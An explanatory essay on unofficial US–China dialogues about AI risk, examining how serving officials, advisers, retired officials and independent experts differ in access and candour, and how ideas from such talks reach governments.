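# Serving officials, retired officials and independent experts in unofficial AI talks

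## What are unofficial AI talks, and who takes part in them?

Unofficial AI talks are meetings at which people from different countries discuss the dangers and uses of artificial intelligence without negotiating for their governments. Think tanks and universities usually organise the talks between the United States and China, often with funding from private foundations. The participants are mostly professors, policy researchers, company executives, former diplomats and retired officers. They cannot sign agreements, but they can explain how their own side sees a problem, try out proposals that no ministry has approved, and take home what they heard. Official talks are rare. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed in May 2026 to begin again.

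### The three tracks

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" according to who attends. Track I is official diplomacy between people authorised to speak for their governments. Track II brings together people who do not represent their governments, though some may have close links to them. In Track 1.5, serving officials take part in an unofficial role alongside non-officials.

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) classifies unofficial talks solely by whether government officials are present, calling them Track 1.5 if they are and Track II if they are not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that runs both kinds of dialogue, applies much the same test. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* cites a China–US dialogue on nuclear strategy as an example of Track 1.5. Think-tank experts and retired officials met active government and military officials in that dialogue,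 which ran from 2004 to 2019. A series of talks can also change track. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track I.

The presence test works well for a colonel on active duty or a physicist who has never worked for a ministry, but less well for people in between. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former official who now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described Track II as dialogue between former officials and experts without a government affiliation. By that description, a minister who left office last month is already an outsider. A professor on a ministry's advisory committee is harder to place, because the professor advises the ministry but holds no office.

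Officials join Track 1.5 meetings "in a personal capacity", meaning that they speak as individuals and commit neither their employer nor their government. Jennifer Staats of USIP says the format appeals to officials because they can go beyond their talking points and explore new ideas without fear that their comments will become public. Non-officials rely on the same understanding. At a public event about one of these dialogues, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the American wargame designer Jacquelyn Schneider said that nobody on the panel could speak directly for either side's military. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of cyberspace, introduced a view on the future of AI as purely personal. R. David Edelman, an American participant who has also served in government, said the arrangement gives governments "total deniability", because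 they can take up an idea or walk away from it. Speaking in a personal capacity is only a convention, though, and a listener may still take a serving general's private opinion as a hint of policy.

Another convention is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or whom the speaker works for. They can therefore pass an idea to a ministry without naming its source. The rule protects speakers less in a small group, where a remark about missile-warning procedures may identify the only retired officer present. Some organisers prefer stricter terms, such as holding talks "off the record", which usually means that nobody reports the remarks at all.

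### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing convene the best-documented American–Chinese series of talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled at the Brookings event that people from Brookings proposed a bilateral dialogue to the centre's chair, Fu Ying, after a July 2019 forum at Tsinghua that included a session on AI. The first round took place in Beijing that October.

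Both sides chose well-known former officials to lead them. Fu Ying had been a vice minister of foreign affairs, an ambassador in London, Canberra and Manila, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's parliament, according to the biographical note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. Fu's counterpart was John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, wrote that they had helped lead the first three rounds and had agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential until then, about fourteen months after the talks began. They also stressed that the shared conclusions were the experts' own and not necessarily either government's.

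By January 2025 Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon under secretary, was leading the American delegation. In 2026 Edelman and Xiao appeared on stage as counterparts at a United Nations conference in Geneva. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest have funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which names neither government as a funder. The dialogue had held nine rounds by February 2024, eleven by January 2025 and fourteen by June 2026. At the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, more than forty members of the two teams discussed loss of control over AI systems, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear and biological security, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

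Much of the method is meant to get people to speak beyond their prepared positions. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said at the 2025 event that the teams published nothing at first and left time for dinners and side conversations. In the early rounds, each side also wrote memos setting out how it thought AI systems fail. The memos addressed the worry that if each country believes the other does not understand the technology's failures and is neglecting safeguards, each has a reason to cut corners too. Schneider wrote crisis scenarios in which either country could have caused the accident, and when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side.

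The best-known product is a pair of glossaries, often described as a single shared one. The American and Chinese experts each wrote their own definitions so that each side could see what the other meant. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that by February 2023 the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and that the two had reached a joint interpretation of 25. The American text appeared in August 2024, with nine more terms added in March 2025 and another in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). It draws on government publications where possible but carries a disclaimer of any official standing. Its entry on weapons begins with ammunition, equipment and weapons systems, in language taken largely from the Pentagon's dictionary. The Chinese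 entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), begins with instruments of attack and defence and divides them into offensive and defensive weapons. The teams later turned to AI risk. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

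The teams also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the law of war and stay under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle on nuclear weapons in November 2024. Members of both delegations have also published together. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, for example, three of them respond to a paper by a fourth, Kyle Chan.

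The Chinese centre's 2024 report names seventeen people on its team. Two are retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. One directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, and most of the rest hold university posts in fields from international relations to human–computer interaction. The list ends with an unusual line about "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Because these members are unnamed, outsiders have to take the Track II label on trust, though the line is not evidence that serving officials attend.

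### Counting the delegates of October 2025

In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing, with AI as one of its main subjects. The discussions were off the record, but *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) lists every delegate's name and position beneath the agreed text. Sixteen delegates were Chinese and eight were American.

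The count below groups delegates by current affiliation, not past career, using the first position printed after each name.

| Current tie, by first printed position | Chinese side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| Government, military or ruling-party post | 0 | 0 |
| Appointment to advise a government | 0 | 0 |
| Post at a public university or state academy | 9 | 1 |
| Company, fund, association, private university or other body | 7 | 7 |
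| Total | 16 | 8 |

On paper, this was a Track II meeting, with no serving official on either side. The third row needs more care because Chinese public universities and academies answer to the state and its ruling party in ways that an American public university does not. The only American in that row is Dennis Blair, the delegation leader, whose post as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina does not tie him to the US government.

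The classification of all seven Chinese delegates in the fourth row is doubtful. Four of them, including the delegation leader Xu Lin, have positions in industry or finance associations, which in China often work closely with ministries. Li Wei is an executive of the silicon-wafer group NSIG, Wang Hongmei sits on the boards of a bank and of a technology company that carries the name of the state-owned China Southern Airlines, and Wen Zhumu runs a cyberspace security institute whose ownership is not apparent from its name. Moving all seven up a row would put the entire Chinese delegation in state-linked institutions. Gong Ke's classification is doubtful for a different reason. Gong directs an institute for China's AI development strategy under the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and "serving adviser" would be more accurate if the government regularly consults Gong on that strategy.

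The list also omits participants' past positions. The organisers describe the participants as "former officials and experts", but readers cannot tell from the list which are which. Blair, for example, is a retired admiral who served as President Obama's first director of national intelligence. Current posts therefore show that nobody openly represented a government, but they are little guide to how close the delegates were to one.

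### Types of participant

Comparing participants by their ties to government means considering both their current posts and their past careers. Most participants fall into one of five types.

A serving official holds a government, military or ruling-party post at the time of the talks. The active officers in the old nuclear dialogue were serving officials, and their presence made it Track 1.5.

A serving adviser works outside the civil service but advises a government through an appointment, a committee or regular consultation. That position can end abruptly, so someone who joins a dialogue as an adviser may be a private citizen soon afterwards. In the United States, the Defense Policy Board gives senior Pentagon officials outside advice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed its members by memo in April 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory bodies, and by August the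 Pentagon was setting up a new board of up to twenty people, as Bertuca reported in *Defense Policy Board renewed* (2025).

Retired officials are the most visible group in the American–Chinese talks, and it is useful to divide them by how recently they left office. Those who left recently still know the internal arguments and have former colleagues in important posts. Officials who retired long ago have standing and experience, but the issues and the people in government have changed since they left. No fixed number of years separates the two groups, and an election can suddenly move an American from one to the other. John Allen had left government service years before the first Brookings–Tsinghua round, while Kahl had been out for only months when he joined the talks.

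An independent expert is a scientist or scholar who has no government post or advisory appointment and has never had a career in government. The researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series for leading scientists, fit this definition most closely. A professor at a Chinese state university can also qualify while drawing a state salary, so "independent" describes the person's role and does not imply that they are free from state influence.

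People move between these types. Within six years of the start of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in 2019, Colin Kahl had been an academic, a senior official and a recently retired one. CISAC's *Colin H. Kahl*, the biography on the website of Stanford's security studies centre, gives the dates. He taught political science, then served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2009 to 2011 and as Vice President Biden's national security adviser from 2014 to 2017. He was out of government when the dialogue began, and was at Stanford just before he was sworn in as under secretary of defense for policy on 28 April 2021, according to Defense News. In that post he oversaw a national defense strategy built around the "pacing challenge" from China. He left in July 2023. In January 2025 he said he had headed the American delegation "for the past couple of years", and ten days later the administration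 he had served left office. Chinese participants who met him in 2024 were talking to someone who had recently shaped American military policy towards their country and might do so again after a later election.

### Access and candour

Participants can be useful for their access or their candour. Access is the ability to get a message heard by people who make or prepare decisions. Candour is the willingness and freedom to depart from the official position, admit doubts and explore concessions. A participant may have one without the other. For example, no official may ever read what a scholar said at a meeting in Munich, even if it was new. An official may report the whole discussion to the ministry but have heard and offered only what both ministries already knew.

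Many people in the field assume that the closer someone is to government, the more access they have and the less candidly they speak. USIP observes that the absence of officials can make discussion more open. Edelman concedes that Track II can never claim more access than Track I, but hopes that it makes up for this with better ideas. The digital economy delegates wrote that experts in both countries see room for agreement where officials, under short-term political pressure, have found no workable approach. All three sources run or attend unofficial talks and have reason to think well of them.

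The belief is plausible, but it assumes that people closer to government have more access to officials and less freedom to speak, and the delegates above don't all fit that pattern. A professor at a state university may have to speak carefully and still know nobody in the ministry. An adviser may be listened to precisely for saying what officials' own staff will not. Even USIP credits serving officials with some candour, since it lists the chance to leave their talking points behind among the main strengths of Track 1.5. If the belief is right, an organiser can gain candour only by giving up access, and vice versa; otherwise, some participants will bring both and others neither, and their job titles will be a poor guide to which.

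## How does what is said in the room reach a government?

The people who decide AI policy are seldom at the dinners and side conversations where participants in unofficial talks speak most freely, so someone has to tell them what was said. Scholars call this movement of ideas and information into government policy or official negotiation "transfer". *Interactive Problem Solving* (1998), by the Harvard social psychologist Herbert Kelman, describes transfer as the ultimate goal of the confidential workshops he began running for Israelis and Palestinians in 1971.

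### From a remark to a decision

An idea from the talks reaches government use in five steps: someone voices it, the other side believes it, a participant carries it home, a person with authority hears it, and that person uses it. Ideas can easily be lost along the way. If each idea had a 70% chance of surviving each step, and the steps were independent, about one in six would be used.

Serving officials tend not to speak candidly, because listeners may treat whatever they say as policy. Chinese participants of all kinds can also be guarded in formal sessions. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises donors and has funded several of these dialogues, interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers for its review, *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. The review reports that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the party line, then talk more candidly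 between sessions. Several interviewees recommended evening drinks to encourage these informal conversations.

The other side also has to believe what it hears. At a nuclear dialogue that Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, held with Chinese experts, the Chinese delegates gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to a Reuters report that Founders Pledge cites. The assurance is useful only if the Americans think the delegates know their government's intentions and are being honest about them. They may doubt that an independent expert knows those intentions, or that a serving official is being honest, since reassuring a rival is part of an official's job. On a technical question, such as how an AI system goes wrong, the expert is probably easier to believe.

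Participants can also forget or hold back what they learned once they return home. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, described "unlearning" among Israelis and Palestinians who met repeatedly over several years in meetings he ran with Kelman. Each time, he saw signs that participants could not always apply what they had understood at the previous meeting to new events, which they had heard about at home only from their own side. Participants who do remember may keep quiet, or qualify an idea until it loses its force, because they fear being accused of siding with the enemy. This pressure is probably strongest for people with a position to protect. A serving adviser, for example, may be sure of a hearing but still limit the message to what the ministry will tolerate.

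Independent experts are the most likely to fail at the fourth step, since they may not know anyone who prepares decisions. Officials who retired long ago may have contacts who have retired too. How many people need to hear the idea depends on the government. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that the centralised Soviet system, though seemingly closed to outsiders, sometimes helped their ideas because the general secretary's support could overcome opposition from powerful institutions. Founders Pledge thinks something similar might be true of China under Xi Jinping, but calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

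Even a participant with excellent contacts cannot make a government use an idea. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) draws on the views of 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants on the wars in Yemen and Syria. People in both countries were trying to carry ideas from unofficial (track two) talks into official (track one) talks, and had mostly failed. Official talks had stalled, funding came and went, and organisers did not coordinate well enough to deliver joint messages. Interviewees gave few details about the successes they mentioned, and none of the successes they described in detail came from an initiative that women led or took part in. One participant in Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." The unofficial American–Chinese AI talks had a similar problem during the two-year gap in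 official talks after Geneva.

Rouhana pointed out that a proposal one side dismisses may become useful after a change in leadership or the balance of power. It may also be forgotten before then.

### Routes into government

Organisers can carry the message themselves. Founders Pledge tells funders to look for organisers who have a plan for transfer, such as trips to Washington, policy roundtables or private briefings. It says a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including briefings before and after. Officials can ask questions in a briefing. A written readout may reach more offices, but under the Chatham House Rule it omits the names that would help an analyst judge how much weight to give a remark. Organisers can also publish a joint statement, which can put pressure on both governments at once, although participants are unlikely to sign anything they could not defend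 at home.

Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect participants to brief their own governments, even when no official has attended. Private debriefs depend on whom a participant knows, and former officials often talk to old colleagues. Some participants later take office and bring what they learned with them.

Ideas also pass from governments into unofficial talks. Officials sometimes ask participants to float a proposal to see how the other side reacts before risking it in official talks. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, described one case in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran said the American side used Track II dialogues to float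 ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks at their 2023 summit.

Beran held the relevant post at the time, so her account is better evidence than most. She also has an interest in such dialogues being seen as valuable, because when she spoke to NPR she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several. But the ideas she described started with people who already had the authority to use them, an advantage that a professor's proposal lacks.

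### Collectors and false claims

Some participants attend to collect information for an intelligence service. One interviewee told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Organisers accept this because a collector's report is a route into government, and perhaps a quick one. A participant in an American–Chinese dialogue on AI and biological risks told the news site DefenseScoop that the Americans wanted to pass information to the Chinese side, and that "it's faster if they write a report" and send it through their own intelligence channels. A collector's presence also suggests that the other government thinks the dialogue is worth its attention.

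People collecting information for a government can learn more than what participants propose. They can see who attends, who defers to whom, whether participants listen respectfully to an eminent safety scientist or ignore them, and how people's expressions change when someone raises a particular form of arms control.

Participants sometimes speak candidly even though everyone expects what they say to be reported back to governments. According to Founders Pledge, they use formal sessions to put the official position on record because those sessions are easy to monitor. They speak more freely in side conversations, which are harder to overhear and let the listener choose what to pass on.

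Governments can use the same routes to spread false information. A delegation might exaggerate its country's military AI, for instance, and frighten the other side into developing its own faster. Outsiders have trouble checking such a claim, because satellite pictures may show a data centre but not what its software can do.

Organisers try to guard against this by "hotwashing" participants, a military term for a review held straight after an event. Founders Pledge recommends starting before the meeting by warning participants that some people on the other side have more than one role and may report everything to their government. Afterwards, organisers and participants go over what they heard and discuss which claims may be false or exaggerated. The briefing for officials should mention if a claim came without evidence. Intelligence analysts can then compare the claim with other information,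 such as trends in the supply of computer hardware if the claim is about a large AI project.

Comparing accounts from different dialogues would also help, because it might expose several delegations telling the same false story, but organisers coordinate very little. A debrief cannot easily catch an error that the speaker sincerely believes.

### Kelman's dilemma

Kelman wanted his workshops to change how participants understood the conflict, and then to bring those changes into the political debates and decisions of their societies. Kelman and Cohen (1976), in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, recognised that the requirements of these two aims may conflict. People find it easier to change their minds in private, when nothing is recorded and they don't have to defend a position. But to change policy they need standing at home, and people with standing usually have positions to defend.

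Kelman set out the workshop rules in an article for *Pioneers in Peace Psychology*, a journal issue that Wessells, McKay and Roe edited in 2010. In a typical one-off workshop, three to six people from each side met for two and a half days with a small team of academic facilitators, who had already spent four or five hours with each side separately. Nobody could attribute remarks to a named participant afterwards. There was no audience or publicity, and Kelman refused to tape the sessions even for research. The university setting helped because participants could treat the discussion as "just academic". Nobody expected them to reach an agreement.

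These rules make it safer to try out an unfamiliar idea, but nobody leaves with a document to show a minister. Kelman relaxed one of these rules for a working group that met between 1994 and 1999. Its members had to look for agreement because the group's purpose was to write joint papers on the issues in the final negotiations between Israel and the Palestinians.

Kelman's answer also depended on his choice of participants. He told Nicholasen, in *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, that he preferred people who were politically influential "but not bound by an official position". Someone from a foreign ministry would be "too constrained" by the constant worry that others would take a remark as policy. Kelman therefore invited members of parliament, party activists, former ministers and officers, journalists, and academics who wrote for newspapers or appeared on television. He looked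 for people near the political centre who were willing to explore a negotiated solution. Serving officials came only occasionally, though some participants had held official or advisory posts and were likely to hold them again.

This compromise depends on having influential people outside government who can speak for themselves. Such people may be harder to find in China. Founders Pledge assumes that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. If so, a professor with no government post may have much the same worry as Kelman's diplomat.

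### Rouhana's criticism

Kelman believed that the workshops had contributed to the Oslo Accords, which others negotiated through a separate channel. He said the workshops had trained people who could negotiate productively, produced information and ideas that the negotiators used, and helped create a political atmosphere in which both sides were open to a new relationship. Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for these claims.

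The criticism applies to the whole field. Rouhana distinguished between what happens in a workshop, the change it is supposed to produce in participants, and the effect on the conflict outside. A claim of influence needs evidence that the workshop changed the participants and that the changed participants affected the conflict. Practitioners had usually described their methods too loosely for anyone else to repeat them, and most had left their wider goals vague. Researchers could use the ordinary methods of social science to study whether a workshop changed its participants. Whether those participants then affected the conflict is much harder to establish, because so many other things affect it at the same time.

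The Oslo process shows how hard it is to trace a government's decision to unofficial talks. Rouhana listed several other reasons for Israel's government to consider talking to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO): continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the PLO's weakness after the Gulf War, the fall of the Soviet Union and the regional dominance of the United States. Years of unofficial meetings, numbering in the hundreds, may have built support for negotiation that became useful once the government was ready, but Rouhana saw no evidence that they had made it ready.

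Rouhana still thought unofficial talks could matter, and did not want to judge them by whether they produced a treaty. Rouhana proposed that practitioners state in advance which changes they expected and how those changes might affect the conflict, so that others could test or at least assess the argument. Rouhana also warned that practitioners tend to overestimate the effect of their own work. The same caution applies to the organisers, participants and funders of AI dialogues, who supply most of the public accounts of what those dialogues achieve.

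### The warning of 2020

In one reported case, unofficial talks conveyed a warning about war. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently came to believe that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea, as an "October surprise" before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that no surprise attack was coming and that he would call ahead if the United States were ever going to attack.

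How the fear reached the Pentagon is less certain. A former American policymaker who worked there at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials were so worried that they sent signals through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The interviewee said the message "filtered to us" and became important enough for defence leaders to call their counterparts and deny that an attack was planned.

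This account of the channel rests on one interview with an unnamed person. It does not identify the dialogues or the people who passed the message on, so readers cannot tell whether those people were serving officials, retired officials or scholars. American intelligence agencies may also have learned of the same fears by other means, in which case Milley might have called anyway.

If the account is right, this message was unusually easy to pass on and act on. Chinese officials wanted Washington to hear it, the American participants had little reason to tone it down, and the Pentagon could respond with a telephone call. A proposal to limit military AI would be harder to act on, because the government receiving it would have to change a policy and probably overcome opponents at home.

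### The disputed origin of the 2024 nuclear statement

The largest claim for the influence of the AI dialogues comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in unofficial talks on military AI. He told NPR that the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was "only possible" because of years of quiet Track II dialogue on the subject.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had endorsed the principle, but the governments had also met in Geneva six months before the statement. Each government may have had its own reasons to favour the principle too, as it is hard to see what either leader would gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

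"Only possible" is a claim about what would have happened without the Track II talks, which nobody can test directly. Documents and testimony could still help answer the question. An internal memo might show an official borrowing language from a dialogue, or a member of the negotiating team might recall where the proposal came from, as Beran did for the military talks. Shanahan gave NPR neither kind of evidence, and he takes part in the kind of diplomacy he was crediting.

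More plausibly, the dialogues made the principle familiar and gave officials some confidence that the other side would accept it. That would fit the view of Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who told NPR that Track II can "buy time" and prepare the ground but needs some support from both governments to work.

### Does Track II make official diplomacy more effective?

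Comparing many conflicts might help with the problem of judging a single case. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt compared attempts at mediation, in which a third party tries to help the sides in a conflict reach a settlement. According to Founders Pledge's summary of the results, official mediation generally worked better than unofficial mediation, and was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks supported it. If that factor refers to the success rate, 50 settlements in every 100 attempts would become 60.

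The difference may not be due to the unofficial talks, because nobody assigned them to conflicts at random. Founders Pledge points out that parties to less intense disputes may be more willing to accept mediation, that organisers may choose conflicts where they expect to succeed, and that parties who badly want a settlement may invite more kinds of help. Each of these would make Track II look more useful than it was.

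A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that unofficial talks have no effect, and that mediators settle 70% of easy disputes and 40% of hard ones. Official mediators working alone take on 30 easy disputes and 60 hard ones, and settle 45 of the 90. Unofficial talks accompany another 90 disputes, 60 easy and 30 hard, and mediators settle 54. The settlement rate is 1.2 times as high in the second group, although the talks contributed nothing.

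Researchers can adjust for the difficulty of a dispute if they can measure it, but the parties' private willingness to settle is hard to observe. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if unofficial organisers tended to choose the hardest conflicts to resolve. Founders Pledge, which has reason to welcome the finding, calls it weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence about the American–Chinese AI talks, where no mediator is trying to end a war. Comparing tracks also cannot show whether a serving officer, a retired ambassador or a computer scientist made the difference.

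## What do serving officials and advisers bring, and what does their presence cost?

A serving official who hears a useful idea at an unofficial meeting can write it into a briefing paper the following week. A serving adviser has access to decision-makers but no power to decide, and so can only recommend the idea. Officials are also constrained in what they say, because they know that foreign listeners will reasonably take their remarks as a sign of their ministry's views. An adviser with a university chair can say that a remark was only an academic's opinion, and some listeners may accept that.

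### Two Chinese advisers

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, is among the best-documented serving advisers on AI. Tsinghua's undated biography, *Lan Xue*, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. It also lists him as a non-resident fellow at Brookings, the American host of the dialogue with Tsinghua. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (July 2026) includes the committee post but not the counsellorship. *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), published in Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, also describes him as the committee's chair. Xue was therefore still a government adviser on AI in the summer of 2026, though he may no longer have been a counsellor.

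Both universities list Xue's academic posts first. Sorting delegates by their first listed position, as in the count of the October 2025 meeting, would therefore group him with scholars who have never advised a government.

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has served on the same committee and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, where they often advise senior party figures. In 2021, for instance, an advisory body that Xue chaired for the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control.

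Xue and Zeng also helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders presented it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and rival groups were soon competing to run it. The idea from abroad took about fifteen months to become a Chinese organisation, and Singer and colleagues consider its claims of government support credible.

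However, the association adopted only part of the foreign model. It represents China abroad and advises the government, but unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test AI models. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, the advisers succeeded with the part of the idea that the leadership already had a use for.

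An American equivalent of Xue is harder to find, especially since the Pentagon dismissed its outside advisers in 2025. Serving American officials are scarce in unofficial talks too. In *Why Do We Do Track Two?*, Lennon (2006) drew on 67 interviews about three unofficial security networks, two in the Asia-Pacific and one on Russia. He concluded that American policymakers would rarely take part but benefited from one-page summaries or personal briefings afterwards.

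### Current knowledge and a short route home

People in government know which arguments are going on inside it this month, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI, told NPR that such talks help each side understand the other's red lines and how it makes decisions. Inside knowledge can also correct basic mistakes. Founders Pledge notes, for example, that Chinese participants sometimes overestimate how much control the White House has over the rest of the American government and the media.

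Governments can misunderstand each other about what a meeting is for. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, said on a Brookings podcast that the official AI talks in Geneva in 2024 were "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Hass had left government years earlier, so he was speaking as an informed outsider. An earlier unofficial meeting that included the people drafting the two agendas might have exposed the mismatch.

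Officials can also learn how the other side sees their policies. Jennifer Staats of USIP says they can use Track 1.5 talks to get reactions to a tentative proposal and improve it before it enters the official process. If official talks break down, the same policymakers can keep exchanging views there.

When an official with authority over the subject is in the room, nobody has to take an idea back to the government or find someone there to listen. In the earlier example, an idea had to get through five steps, each with a 70% chance, and governments used about one in six. Having the official there removes two of those steps, so governments use about one in three. But if the official's presence also makes everyone else more cautious and halves the chance that anyone voices the idea, the figure falls back to about one in six.

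R. David Edelman told the Brookings podcast that people in government don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and rely on outsiders for that work. According to Founders Pledge, a report by the research institute RAND also stressed that participants on the two sides should be of equivalent rank. An organiser who secures a deputy minister from one country may therefore have to find a counterpart of the same rank from the other.

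### Why they are guarded

Secrecy rules are the most obvious reason officials hold back in these talks. Lennon observes that security policy is more closed to outsiders than other fields because so much of the work requires a clearance. An official who has read secret reports about a rival's AI systems cannot use them to correct a professor's mistake. Even a refusal to comment can give something away if the official has talked freely about every other subject, so the safest course is to say little about any of them.

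A government's policy may require participants to be vague. David Santoro of Pacific Forum, quoted by Founders Pledge, wrote that Chinese participants in nuclear dialogues shared much less than Americans did, partly because China's nuclear policy depends on ambiguity.

Officials and advisers also worry that listeners will treat a personal opinion as a commitment, which is why Kelman preferred not to invite diplomats. Xue and Zeng faced a similar problem in public at the end of April 2026, when they joined a discussion on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript and some of the reaction. Fox News called the pair "Chinese AI governance officials", while a *Washington Post* editorial called them "two Chinese academics". Both men had university or research posts and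 had worked on a national committee, so each label had some basis.

Zeng and Xue spoke frankly about the technology on the panel. Zeng said that nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from causing a catastrophe. He added that he and Xue had both backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence. Xue called international efforts on AI risk fragmented and not effective enough. He was more careful when Sanders asked what China was doing, describing its principles, laws and company commitments and acknowledging that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there" without saying what they were. A televised panel would make most people careful, but advisers may well do the same in private, speaking freely about the dangers of AI and cautiously about their own government's handling of them.

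Chinese participants may also have to report on the conversation. Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, complained about the rules in a 2021 proposal to the national political advisory body, of which he was a member. The South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'* quotes him as saying that some institutes required two people to approve a meeting with foreigners, demanded a detailed report afterwards, and barred their experts from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year.

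Such a report can carry an idea into the Chinese system, but participants must decide, as they speak, whether they could defend a remark in writing. If several people from one delegation report separately, leaving something out is risky too. A limit of two meetings a year would be awkward for any long-running series. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue averaged about two rounds a year, so one extra meeting could have put a regular participant over the limit. Jia described the practice of some institutes, not a national rule, and the restrictions may have changed since.

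Jia used his position as an adviser to tell the authorities that their restrictions were damaging the advice they received, though he accepted that some limits were necessary. An adviser may be bolder with their own government than with foreigners, so a foreign delegation that hears only cautious remarks can easily underestimate how frankly the same person speaks at home.

### Prepared statements and private talk

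These pressures help to explain why organisers hear prepared statements in formal sessions and franker talk at the bar. Almost everyone Founders Pledge interviewed said that people had to meet in person, because video calls leave no room for side conversations and are easier to overhear. A busy official who gives an opening speech and leaves before dinner therefore misses the informal conversations, which are more useful than the speech.

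Public accounts of meetings with serving officials seldom show whether anyone said anything new. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes a meeting of about forty people that August, run by the Communist Party's International Department with the Asia Society, an American non-profit. The department's head, Liu Haixing, told them that the two countries had been following the direction set by their leaders, and the department described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Less than a month later, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the same three adjectives for official trade consultations. The phrase is a diplomatic formula and doesn't show how candid either meeting was.

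### Floating an idea without taking over

Officials can use a dialogue without attending it. In the clearest example, Sarah Beran describes how the Biden administration used Track II meetings to test possible levels and topics for renewed military talks before negotiating them formally.

Beran told NPR that "we floated some ideas", which leaves open whether officials spoke at the meetings themselves or asked others to speak for them. Either way, the government used the dialogue for a narrow purpose. A foreign participant can react usefully to the level of a meeting and its list of topics without revealing military secrets. The participants did not need to know what Washington would finally accept, and they had nothing to sign. Nothing in the account suggests that officials set the agenda for the rest of the discussion.

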